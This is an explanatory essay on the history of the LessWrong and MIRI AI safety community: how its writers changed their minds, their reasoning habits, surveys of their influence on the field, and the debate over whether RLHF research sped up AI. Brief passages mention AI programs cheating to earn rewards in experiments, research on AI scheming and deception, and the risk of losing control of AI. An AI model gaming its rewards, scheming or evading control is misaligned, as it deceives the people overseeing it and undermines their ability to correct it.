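Christiano also wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of losing control very soon, marking the view as new. Forum writers had been flagging such changes for years. *Other Existential Risks* (2010) opens with a note, added by its writer in February 2014, that MIRI had changed a great deal and the old criticisms no longer applied. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a speaker who was evidently Muehlhauser said he had switched his priority from strategy to technical research at the start of that year, and distinguished his reasons from Yudkowsky's.

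Karnofsky's long 2016 account of changing his mind did the most to change where money went. Salamon also publicly doubted CFAR's methods, and Dai publicly doubted updateless decision theory, though these doubts were awkward for their own projects. Scientists have long praised people for admitting they changed their minds, and Bayesian statistics has a formula for updating beliefs. The forum added upvotes and respect for people who did this publicly, which made it easier to do.

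### What would change the decision?

Muehlhauser's 2013 post also explained how to find the uncertainty that matters most. Suppose an advertising campaign will lose $5 million if it fails and make $40 million if it works, and the chance of failure is 40 per cent. Running the campaign risks an expected loss of 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. Cancelling it gives up an expected 0.6 × $40 million, or $24 million. The company should therefore run the campaign, and no research into whether it will work is worth more than $2 million. Hubbard found that his clients usually spent most of their effort measuring things that could not have changed their decisions.

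Decision analysts had worked out this mathematics by the 1960s. CFAR's double crux applies a similar idea, without the arithmetic, to an argument between two people, and Muehlhauser's 2017 guide to reasoning transparency applies it to written reports. Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents shows why this is useful. He had said in 2012 how much his case depended on the distinction, so when he stopped believing it, he and his readers could see that his conclusion was in doubt.

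Estimating marginal impact, or what one more dollar or worker would achieve, is a related habit. Economists have reasoned this way since the 1870s, and GiveWell did so independently of LessWrong. The forum mostly argued about how far to trust the estimates. In 2011 Karnofsky warned donors not to take them literally. Suppose that charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and that somebody estimates 1,000 units for a new charity, with a standard error of 1,000. If both follow a bell curve, the best combined estimate is

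(1/1² × 1 + 1/1,000² × 1,000) / (1/1² + 1/1,000²) ≈ 1.001.

Karnofsky argued that an estimate of enormous benefit should barely change our view of a charity when the estimate is so uncertain. A forum contributor replied at length in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on assuming that charities' effectiveness follows a bell curve, which treats an enormously effective charity as practically impossible from the start. If a few charities are thousands of times better than the rest, the same estimate deserves more attention. Karnofsky agreed that a possible vast benefit does not disqualify a charity, but said it does not show that the charity is good either.

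By 2016 Muehlhauser was describing Open Philanthropy's decisions as judgments about what would happen with and without a particular grant. Christiano similarly said he joined OpenAI's board because of the difference the company could make if it rose to the occasion. Critics say such reasoning has also excused harmful work.

### Ideal agents and imaginary cases

Members of the forum often reasoned about perfect agents, or about situations nobody will ever face. Muehlhauser took this style into academic publishing with *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a chapter he wrote with Helm for a 2012 book. They asked readers to imagine an unstoppable genie that will return in fifty years and enforce whatever moral principles they give it. A genie told to maximise pleasure might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that repeat one pleasant experience forever. Muehlhauser and Helm went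 through several such principles to show how hard it is to say what people want. They called their examples "intuition pumps", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Armstrong used an ideal agent to defend what Bostrom had named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an AI's intelligence and its final goals are independent of each other. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, argued for a narrower version in three steps:

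1. Superintelligent agents with almost any goal are possible. One example is AIXI, the mathematical ideal that Yudkowsky used against Karnofsky, which maximises whatever reward its designer specifies. It would need infinite computing power, but Armstrong argued that agents with arbitrary goals are physically possible too.
2. If people can build AI as capable as a human, they can give it a very wide range of goals.
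3. The same is true of any superintelligence that people build, directly or through other AIs.

Stuart Armstrong had posted a version on LessWrong in 2012. In 2018, he and Mindermann again used perfectly rational agents to show that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want.

The method has a long history in economics and philosophy, and it is good at refuting claims that something is impossible. One coherent counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a very intelligent machine would be bound to discover morality and obey it. But the method is a poor guide to what is likely, because a proof that an agent can exist does not show that training a neural network will produce one. Christiano seems to have recognised this limit, since he relied on recent incidents as well as theory in his 2026 statement.

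### What the writers gave up

The Singularity Institute's central plan did not carry over. Muehlhauser and Helm had discussed giving an AI human values before it improved itself beyond anyone's control, and the Institute hoped a small team could do this first. In the October 2013 conversation, one participant already thought the quickest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", whose design would be very different from one that put safety first. Companies later built their systems with machine learning, on a scale no small non-profit could match. By 2024 MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. The next year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international ban on superintelligence. Christiano, too, wrote in 2026 that governments would have to coordinate to make the risk acceptable.

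Many forum members expected a fast takeoff, in which one project would leap from obscurity to superintelligence. Instead, several companies have advanced together for years, selling products at every stage. Yet the fear of sudden acceleration has returned, even for Christiano, who argued for a slow takeoff in 2018. In September 2026 he noted OpenAI's prediction that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. He wrote that the evidence was very uncertain but suggested that AI systems doing AI research might overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. His scenario involved a whole industry with vast data centres rather than a single project.

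The Institute's distance from AI companies has almost entirely disappeared. Christiano went to OpenAI in 2017, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which people move constantly between companies, non-profits and funders. METR's founder and several of its researchers, for example, came from the companies whose models it tests, and it has also hired from Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours.

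### How scholars describe the culture

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) studies this community's "epistemic culture", a sociological term for the practices by which a group of experts decides what counts as knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that the team began in 2022. To find people working on AI safety, the team started with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his company collapsed.

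Ahmed and colleagues concluded that effective altruists, people concerned with the far future and people who study existential risk had merged into one community, and that its recruitment and research strengthen each other. For example, a student joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads papers that other members post. Ahmed told Overthink that most recruits had studied computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics or physics, though some were philosophers, and that they had read the same few books. They put unreviewed research online and quickly built on one another's work.

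The study convincingly explains how the community sustains itself, but it does not compare AI safety with other young fields, which may also recruit through friends and share a reading list. Explaining how people came to a belief also does not show that the belief is false. When somebody linked to the study on LessWrong, none of the three comments engaged with its argument. One reader could not find the main point, another suggested better formatting, and the person who posted the link explained that it was not their paper.

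*From Paperclips to Bombs* measures how the community's writing about AI risk changed. Researchers read a sample of it and then trained a program to classify the rest. They found that discussion turned towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and somewhat further after GPT-4. Most writers discussed the whole range of risks rather than splitting into camps. The community evidently responds to new evidence, although so many people shifting together could also be a sign of conformity.

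Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for five good practices.

| Practice | Papers that followed it |
|---|---|
| Discussing limitations or remaining risk | 9 of 10 |
| Reporting worst-case or adversarial results | 4 of 10 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 of 10 |
| Complete reporting | 1 of 10 |
| Citing independent verification of the main claim | 0 of 10 |

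The first row would fit the forum's habit of admitting uncertainty, but these papers come from the whole field, and Navaie's standard for that practice was easy to meet. In a separate audit, hardly any papers gave a structured account of their uncertainties or put numbers on the remaining risk. The last row looks worse than it is, because new papers can rarely cite a replication when nobody has had time to do one. Navaie coded the ten papers alone as a pilot for a larger study, so the results are only suggestive.

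### Is the community too insular?

These writers also kept the habit of publishing drafts for anyone to criticise. Armstrong published a draft of his orthogonality paper in 2012 and one of his explanation of GPT-4o's behaviour in 2025. Physicists had shared unfinished papers for decades, and programmers on Dai's old mailing lists shared unfinished code, but on LessWrong the draft is often the final version.

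Critics say the community is insular. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported that the same small circle of donors pays for much of the research and training. Coefficient Giving alone had spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. Researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often live with, date and work alongside one another. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a person has to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academic specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from this community reinvent existing methods, as LessWrong writers did with program equilibrium.

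Critics also say that the community gives informal arguments too much weight. Some people in the field agree, and blame a belief that the forum's rules of reasoning were better than those of ordinary science. In a 2025 paper quoted by Transformer, researchers warned that work on scheming by AI systems could repeat the mistakes of the scientists who thought they had taught apes language, because most people studying such behaviour already expected to find it and could easily read too much into what a model does.

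In *Against EA community received wisdom*, an EA Forum contributor argued that nearly every discipline has adopted peer review, and that governments rely on it where they can because decision-makers cannot check technical work themselves. According to *Disciplined iconoclasm*, the economist Tyler Cowen advised people worried about AI to "Publish, publish, publish". Academic readers may otherwise never see the work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it acknowledged that they are central to some researchers.

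Defenders reply that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. A forum post can get detailed criticism within hours. Defenders can also point out that people had to argue informally about dangerous AI before any existed, and that some of their predictions, such as programs that cheat to earn their reward, have since appeared in experiments.

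This is a good reason to post early, but it does not explain why so many researchers never seek outside review afterwards. In 2023 David Krueger, who has worked in both communities, asked some of them why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

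## How much of the field's growth can be credited to these writers?

By one estimate, about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Some chose the work after reading LessWrong, and others have probably never read it. Anyone who credits the early writers with part of this growth has to estimate how many of these people would be doing the same work if the writers had never posted.

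Credit for even a single career is hard to divide. Suppose a student reads an essay on LessWrong, joins a university group and wins a grant, and would have gone into finance without any one of these. Giving the essay, the group and the grant full credit would count the same career three times. The essay would have mattered less if a friend would soon have recommended a similar one, or if the student would have found the field two years later anyway.

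The evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe how the field would have grown without LessWrong. Researchers have asked people what drew them to the field and counted who published what. Cases of scientists who came to worry about AI risk without the forum are more informative, because they show what could have happened if it had never existed.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people who worked on protecting the long-term future, or seemed likely to. AI safety is a large part of that work. The survey was open only to invitees, most of whom were people that staff or their advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. It took about two hours to complete. Leaders of some of the organisations it asked about advised Open Philanthropy on its design.

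Respondents first named the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do. Roughly half of the 867 answers were clearly connected to effective altruism or related communities. The rest included a supportive family and a naturally altruistic character. Respondents then rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. Open Philanthropy gave each influence 1 point when it had slightly helped someone, 3 when it had helped and 10 when it had helped a lot, and subtracted points for harm. No influence received more than 10 per cent of the total.

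These influences scored well on all of Open Philanthropy's measures: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. LessWrong and CFAR formed a second tier, scoring near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Respondents were supposed to count Yudkowsky's writing separately, so LessWrong's score mostly reflects other people's writing there.

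Open Philanthropy also asked the survey's 217 respondents how they first came across these ideas. No individual had introduced more than two of them. A school or university class had introduced about 4 per cent, more than Slate Star Codex had. LessWrong's share was somewhat higher than in the EA Survey, a much larger survey that the research group Rethink Priorities ran the same year. In that survey, 1,912 people said where they had first heard of effective altruism, most commonly from a personal contact (16 per cent), 80,000 Hours (13 per cent) or a book, article or blog post (9 per cent). LessWrong and Slate Star Codex both had smaller shares there than in 2019. LessWrong had topped the list in an early survey of effective altruists, but the organisers of such surveys had recruited many respondents through LessWrong.

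People's answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from its list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences without one. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth chose a top influence from the list that was not among the four factors they had called most important, and left out one that was.

The survey probably understates the forum's early influence. Most of the effects that respondents described happened between 2015 and 2018, after LessWrong's busiest years. If someone who read the forum in 2011 started a university group that recruited a student in 2016, the student would most likely have credited the group. But the sample also leaves out many people who had little to do with the forum, because Open Philanthropy invited people from its own network. A machine learning researcher who learned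 about safety from colleagues was less likely to be invited.

Eli Rose, who ran the survey, warned on the EA Forum that it mostly records success stories. It missed people whom the community had put off entirely. Respondents reported negative feelings more often about influences linked to LessWrong and its style of reasoning than about other influences, so the forum may have driven away some people who would have been useful.

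### A newer survey, and some careers

Open Philanthropy repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations. One of its grantmakers later published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents again named their four most important influences without a list to choose from.

| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
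|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Of the seven writers, only Alexander appears by name in the published results. Yudkowsky, LessWrong and Alexander together account for at most 58 people, or 18 per cent, since some respondents may have named more than one of them. The survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and Open Philanthropy had found some respondents through the programmes it was assessing. It reported that 60 per cent named something its own team was funding, which reflects well on Open Philanthropy, though it pointed out these weaknesses itself.

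The grantmaker also collected career stories, which show that reading LessWrong early was not always enough to bring someone into the field. Neel Nanda, who now works on safety at Google DeepMind, found LessWrong at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Years later he still expected to go into finance, until a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him to try AI safety without being certain about it. Ryan Kidd, who directs the training programme MATS, read the same fan fiction and LessWrong at school but did not expect human-level AI soon. He came back to the idea through effective altruism around 2020.

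Other people worried about AI before they met the community. Max Nadeau decided in high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, and did not know that anyone was working on it. Adam Kaufman had always thought superintelligence would be frightening but assumed it was far away. He joined a reading group at Harvard, and he thinks he owes his job at Redwood Research partly to a conversation in a hot tub with Buck Shlegeris, who had earlier recruited for MIRI.

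The grantmaker chose these people because their careers had gone well, so their stories are only illustrations. But the stories suggest that people could come across the idea that AI might be dangerous more easily than they could find a way to work on the problem. By building organisations and directing money, Salamon, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky may therefore have brought more people into the field than the surveys show, because few respondents would know who set up or funded the programme that helped them.

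### What publication counts can show

Counting papers avoids relying on people's memories, but the result depends on what counts as a publication. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected 707 research papers and 2,138 Alignment Forum posts for *Understanding AI alignment research*. Because most of these are posts, people who mainly write posts look important in such a collection. A count of journal articles would almost entirely omit Dai and Alexander.

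*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped collaboration by linking people who had written papers together. It excluded everyone with only one paper, which left 4,564 authors, about 22 per cent of the original number. Shared authorship is good evidence of collaboration, but this academic approach cannot show whether two authors chose their subject after reading the same blog.

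Rankings of individuals are even less reliable. *The 25 researchers who have published the largest number of academic articles* ranks researchers on existential risk, but a commenter objected that its method mostly measured how people format and label their research. By that method, the University of Louisville was the fifth most productive organisation in the field.

Christiano has the strongest record by academic standards. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four papers it treats as canonical, each with more than 1,000 citations. Christiano co-wrote two of them, the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences and OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. But a citation may come from someone who wants to build a better chatbot and isn't concerned about catastrophe, and other researchers were already learning rewards from human rankings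 before 2017. The citations show that many people used his work, but they don't show that the method would have been missing without him.

Publication dates do not settle the question either. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a marked increase in research from 2015, and *AI Safety for Everyone* dates the growth from 2016. By 2015, LessWrong had been open for six years and many of its core members had stopped posting. The growth followed Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference, but it also coincided with rapid progress in deep learning, which *AI Safety for Everyone* treats as part of the cause.

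ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds that safety research still makes up only about 2 per cent of all AI papers, although the average safety paper had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI papers in general.

### The field's other roots

Scientists worried about intelligent machines long before any of the seven writers did. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might be unable to stop a machine in time if they had given it the wrong purpose. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both drew on Good, so in this part of the argument they revived an existing idea.

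Nick Bostrom had also published on existential risk by 2002, seven years before LessWrong opened, and would probably have written something like *Superintelligence* without the forum. But his years of discussing the subject with Yudkowsky, Shulman and Armstrong influenced the book. The book also reached people who had never used LessWrong. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, received a copy in his first week at university in 2015, studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and later founded Apollo Research.

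Stuart Russell's technical work began independently of these writers. In 1998 he proposed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out somebody's goals from their behaviour, and he later made uncertainty about human goals the basis of his approach to safety. His fear of superintelligence is harder to separate from their influence. The edition of his textbook published around the end of 2009 discussed Yudkowsky's idea of Friendly AI, several years before Russell began to warn the public. He founded a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder.

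Shane Legg, too, was thinking about superintelligence before the forum existed. He finished a doctoral thesis on the subject in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. But he already knew people around the Singularity Institute, whose Canadian branch gave him a prize for the thesis. His interest did not come from LessWrong, but it developed in contact with the people who started it.

The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 brought these groups together with leading AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, had five founders, including the physicist Max Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, and Jaan Tallinn, who had long supported the Singularity Institute. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Tegmark and Musk brought fame and money that nobody on the forum could match, but the Singularity Institute and FHI had spent years developing the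 subject of the meeting.

Much of machine learning safety owes less to these writers. Engineers have always wanted to keep robots from breaking things while they learn, and *AI Safety for Everyone* finds that a large share of the peer-reviewed literature concerns this sort of safe reinforcement learning. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network misidentify it. People studied the flaw because it was puzzling and could matter in practice. The two traditions met in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which described problems such as harmful side effects and cheating for rewards in terms that machine learning researchers could test. Christiano was one of its six authors.

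The field's most famous recruits, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came last. They began campaigning about the danger from AI in 2023, and both said that the new language models had changed their minds about how soon it might come. Interest grew at universities too. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, told Transformer that safety was now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years.

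A field of AI safety would therefore probably exist by now even if LessWrong had never opened. One sceptic on the EA Forum went further in 2026, arguing that films such as *The Terminator* had already spread the idea of dangerous AI, and that companies would have paid for interpretability research anyway because customers dislike products nobody understands. But decades of such films had not produced a research field, and companies have little commercial reason to study dangers that their current products do not pose. When ChatGPT appeared, the field already had research agendas, trained people and a large funder. The early writers and their colleagues deserve much of the credit for that, but less for the growth since 2022, which powerful AI would have caused in some form without them.

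### Skill or luck?

The writers may have been early because they reasoned better than other people, or they may have become prominent because they were early. Richard Ngo defended the first explanation in an online discussion. He had once assumed it was luck that the forum's early members were more right about AI than academics were. He came to believe that a few people are far better than everyone else at this kind of thinking and that a disproportionate number of them had been there from the start, so he lost interest in recruiting large numbers of people.

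Dylan Matthews, a journalist who now works for Coefficient Giving, has given some support to this view. In 2015 he attended a conference on effective altruism and wrote an article for *Vox* criticising its interest in AI. He thought that if the danger were real, computer scientists would be issuing joint statements and insurers would be preparing. In 2026 he wrote that he had been completely wrong. At the conference he had met Shlegeris and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. They had taken the possibility of danger from AI seriously when respected institutions were ignoring it, which is some evidence of good judgment.

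Matthews's recollection is weaker evidence than it looks, because he was remembering people who later succeeded. More than 1,600 people answered the largest of Alexander's forum surveys, and the seven writers make up less than half of 1 per cent of that number. If 1,600 people each answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, one or two would probably get all ten right. A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would hide the names and later careers of everyone who posted regularly between 2009 and 2013 and score their predictions.

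Another participant in Ngo's discussion saw a suspicious amount of "social contagion". About a dozen people who attended the participant's college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. They are unlikely to have all reached the same conclusion separately, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is right. If ten people examine a claim independently and each verdict doubles the odds that it is true, together the verdicts multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the first, the odds only double.

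The contagion argument, that people picked up their worry about AI from others, is strongest against those who joined later. It doesn't explain well why Dai was worried in 1994, when hardly anyone else was. But an early worrier may simply be pessimistic about everything. One commenter suggested that the people who took AI seriously were often the same ones who took COVID seriously in February 2020, then recalled the old joke about economists who predict twice as many recessions as happen.

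Ngo listed explanations other than talent. Blogging was new, and it brought scattered people together in a way that may not happen again. The founders of any field also look brilliant to people who join later, because everyone uses the founders' concepts. Connections added to the early writers' advantage, since someone who knew Yudkowsky in 2010 was well placed to meet the first donors and employers.

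The forum's writers seem to have been much better at choosing an important question than at answering it. They saw that advanced AI might be dangerous and worth preparing for years before most experts did. But many of them also expected a small project to leap suddenly to superintelligence, and the Institute focused on mathematical logic just before neural networks became the dominant approach. These mistakes suggest that the writers did not have exceptional powers of prediction. Luck and connections explain much of the difference between the seven and other thoughtful people who were reading the same posts.

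### Why no established scientist did it first

Dai asked Ngo why the work had been left to "a bunch of kids/students". Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and novelist, had set out much of the argument in a 1993 essay, but as far as Dai knew, he never joined the early mailing lists or contacted anyone in AI safety. Yudkowsky read Vinge as a teenager and at first wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. He turned to safety only around 2000. Bostrom became interested as a doctoral student and needed years to reach a position from which he could found an institute.

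Ngo thought this was normal, because older researchers are attached to existing ideas and have more to lose. Dai disagreed, pointing out that more established researchers had founded cryptography, game theory, decision theory and the theory of computation, though he granted that those fields were narrower and more mathematical at the start. Age may be the wrong comparison, since Turing was in his early twenties when he wrote his founding paper on computation, and Ralph Merkle began his work on public-key cryptography as an undergraduate. But both were at universities and could prove theorems that older colleagues could check. People who worried about superintelligence in 2000 had no experiments to run and no specialist journal.

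In February 2009, the month LessWrong opened, a panel of leading AI researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of their field. Eric Horvitz, then president of the main American AI society, had convened it. Most of the panel doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, though they recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. They had reputations and laboratories, and could have started the field that year if they had been convinced of the danger.

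## Did their influence make AI safer, or speed it up?

The early writers hoped that people would learn to align AI before anyone built a very powerful system. Richard Ngo believes the community they started has mostly pushed the world toward building powerful AI first. In the summer of 2026 he began a series of posts arguing that alignment researchers had done a large share of the work that made AI more capable, and that some of them had gained a lot of power by doing it.

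Ngo saw much of this firsthand. He joined DeepMind in 2018, where he worked on safety, and OpenAI in 2021, and his account includes his own failures. He now works on agent foundations, the kind of theoretical research he judges most favorably, and he admits that readers may discount his account for that reason.

### Ngo's argument

Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, reasons roughly as follows:

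1. The community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities.
2. Its members came to judge projects by their likely effect on that goal. Such judgments depend on guesses about what other people would have done otherwise, and a person who wants an exciting or well-paid job can usually find guesses that justify taking it.
3. Hardly anyone was willing to criticise powerful people in public, so bad justifications went unchallenged. Ngo found that he had once voted down a post critical of OpenAI, probably because he was afraid of alienating the company.
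4. "Alignment research" therefore came to include work that a person who cared only about capabilities would also have chosen.

He is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he thinks nobody can work that out reliably. But he claims that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls "pessimization", should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

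At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the scaling up of the company's language models from GPT-2 to GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger models. John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, then led WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Several safety researchers joined him because a model that can look things up might be more honest. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

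DeepMind's leaders expected advanced AI to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds, and they paid little attention to the first GPT models. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano's co-author on the debate paper, changed that when he arrived from OpenAI. In 2020 he and a colleague started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF.

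In its first paper, Anthropic presented training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. No such assistant existed yet, so the company had to build one, and it became Claude's predecessor.

This is good evidence of who did the work, but much weaker evidence of their motives. Ngo had originally blamed Amodei for publishing OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed how predictably models improve with size. Ngo withdrew the criticism after commenters pointed out that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months, and one said they had heard that Amodei opposed its release. The DeepMind case is his most convincing, since one safety researcher helped turn the company towards language models. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020, and DeepMind could hardly have ignored it for long.

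Of the seven writers, Ngo discusses Christiano the most, although Christiano told him that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Alexander's 2015 essay against OpenAI is one of the few early public objections that Ngo could find. Ngo also discusses Shulman's hedge fund, Situational Awareness, and says it invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. When a reader objected that the fund was not part of the safety community, others pointed to Shulman's role at the fund.

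### How much did RLHF matter?

RLHF, Christiano's best-known work, is the obvious test of the charge. He defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), published that January, two months after the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that he had always meant RLHF as a first step toward harder methods, such as amplification and debate. Those methods also train a model on expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that was impractical. He wanted to show that it could work, find out where it failed, and then fix the failures.

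Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days. He also doubted whether it was wise to delay AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against taxation.

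Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this hard to believe. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra investment of about $10 billion would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. It was a conversational assistant that anyone could use, whereas OpenAI had built its earlier models for software developers, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought OpenAI could have achieved much the same effect with supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples of good conversations. He had seen comparisons of GPT-3.5 trained that way and with RLHF, and thought the difference was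 real but modest.

He also accused Habryka of a kind of double counting. If ChatGPT gets credit for $10 billion of investment, and the invention of the transformer, Microsoft's decision to invest and a dozen other events each get the same credit, the total far exceeds the investment that took place.

The main evidence that Christiano's work sped up AI comes from a paper he helped write. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion. A company that can please its users with such a small model saves a lot of computing, so this kind of training seems commercially important.

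The result is less informative about RLHF itself. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT to imitate human-written answers, then used RLHF. Ngo says the larger model had also been through the imitation training, in which case RLHF would account for most of the gap. But the sentence he quotes from OpenAI mentions only a GPT-3 model. If OpenAI used plain GPT-3, the comparison measures both stages together and does not contradict Christiano's claim that imitation training would have been nearly enough.

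Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, pointed out that the people who judged the answers had also supplied the feedback, so InstructGPT may have learned their particular tastes. Ngo accepted that this could bring the figure of 100 "a long way down". A preference for one model's answers also does not show whether the model can solve harder problems or how investors would have behaved without it.

Ngo's complaint about Christiano's reasoning is stronger than Ngo's use of the number. Christiano knew about this result but did not discuss it when he defended RLHF, and the original version of his post did not mention ChatGPT. A fair assessment of the method's effects needed to address both.

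Demis Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because reinforcement learning seemed too easy a solution, but he later told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had no stake in the argument between Christiano and his critics. RLHF probably mattered more to the first popular chatbots than Christiano's post suggests, though nobody has shown that it mattered as much as Habryka thought.

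In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano said he was confident that Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good anyway. Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and he specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after the success of GPT-3. Ngo replied that the person who would have done the work instead was usually another member of the same community. Schulman had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and people who said they cared about alignment also led the early RLHF work at DeepMind and Anthropic. If each of them went ahead because the others would do it anyway, the group as a whole cannot use that excuse. Even so, other researchers had published the basic approach by 2012, so without this community the delay would more likely have been months or a few years than decades.

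Christiano's critics also have to explain why Yudkowsky, who was critical of OpenAI, praised a follow-up paper on training models to summarise text. He was pleased that the researchers had predicted that the method would fail if they optimised too hard, and had measured when it did. When a commenter mentioned this praise in 2026, Ngo said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

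### Would a delay have made things worse?

Christiano had another defence of RLHF, which could hold even if it did speed up AI. He argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Researchers call this stored-up potential for rapid progress an overhang. Shulman and Sandberg described one in 2010, in which computers were plentiful but the right software didn't yet exist.

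Christiano said he would much prefer the first AI that transforms society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion. Suppose companies can spend at most $10 billion on training a model. If they are spending only $1 billion when AI becomes dangerous, they can immediately buy ten times as much computing, and AI will pass through the dangerous stage quickly. If they are already spending $10 billion, they can get that much more computing only by waiting for better chips. Christiano expected most of the useful safety work to happen during the dangerous stage, when researchers can study deception and other dangerous behaviour in systems capable of it, so a month gained then would be worth more than a month lost earlier.

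Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend speeding up whatever they were working on, whether that was software progress, investment or public awareness of what AI could do. If safety researchers help to use up every kind of slack, nothing is left to slow AI down later. The limit on spending is also not fixed. Impressive products helped to attract the AI investment that made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

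Ngo had also heard the argument from Sam Altman, who told him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the risk of a sudden jump when more computing power became available. Ngo took this seriously until he learned that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power Altman had said he was worried about.

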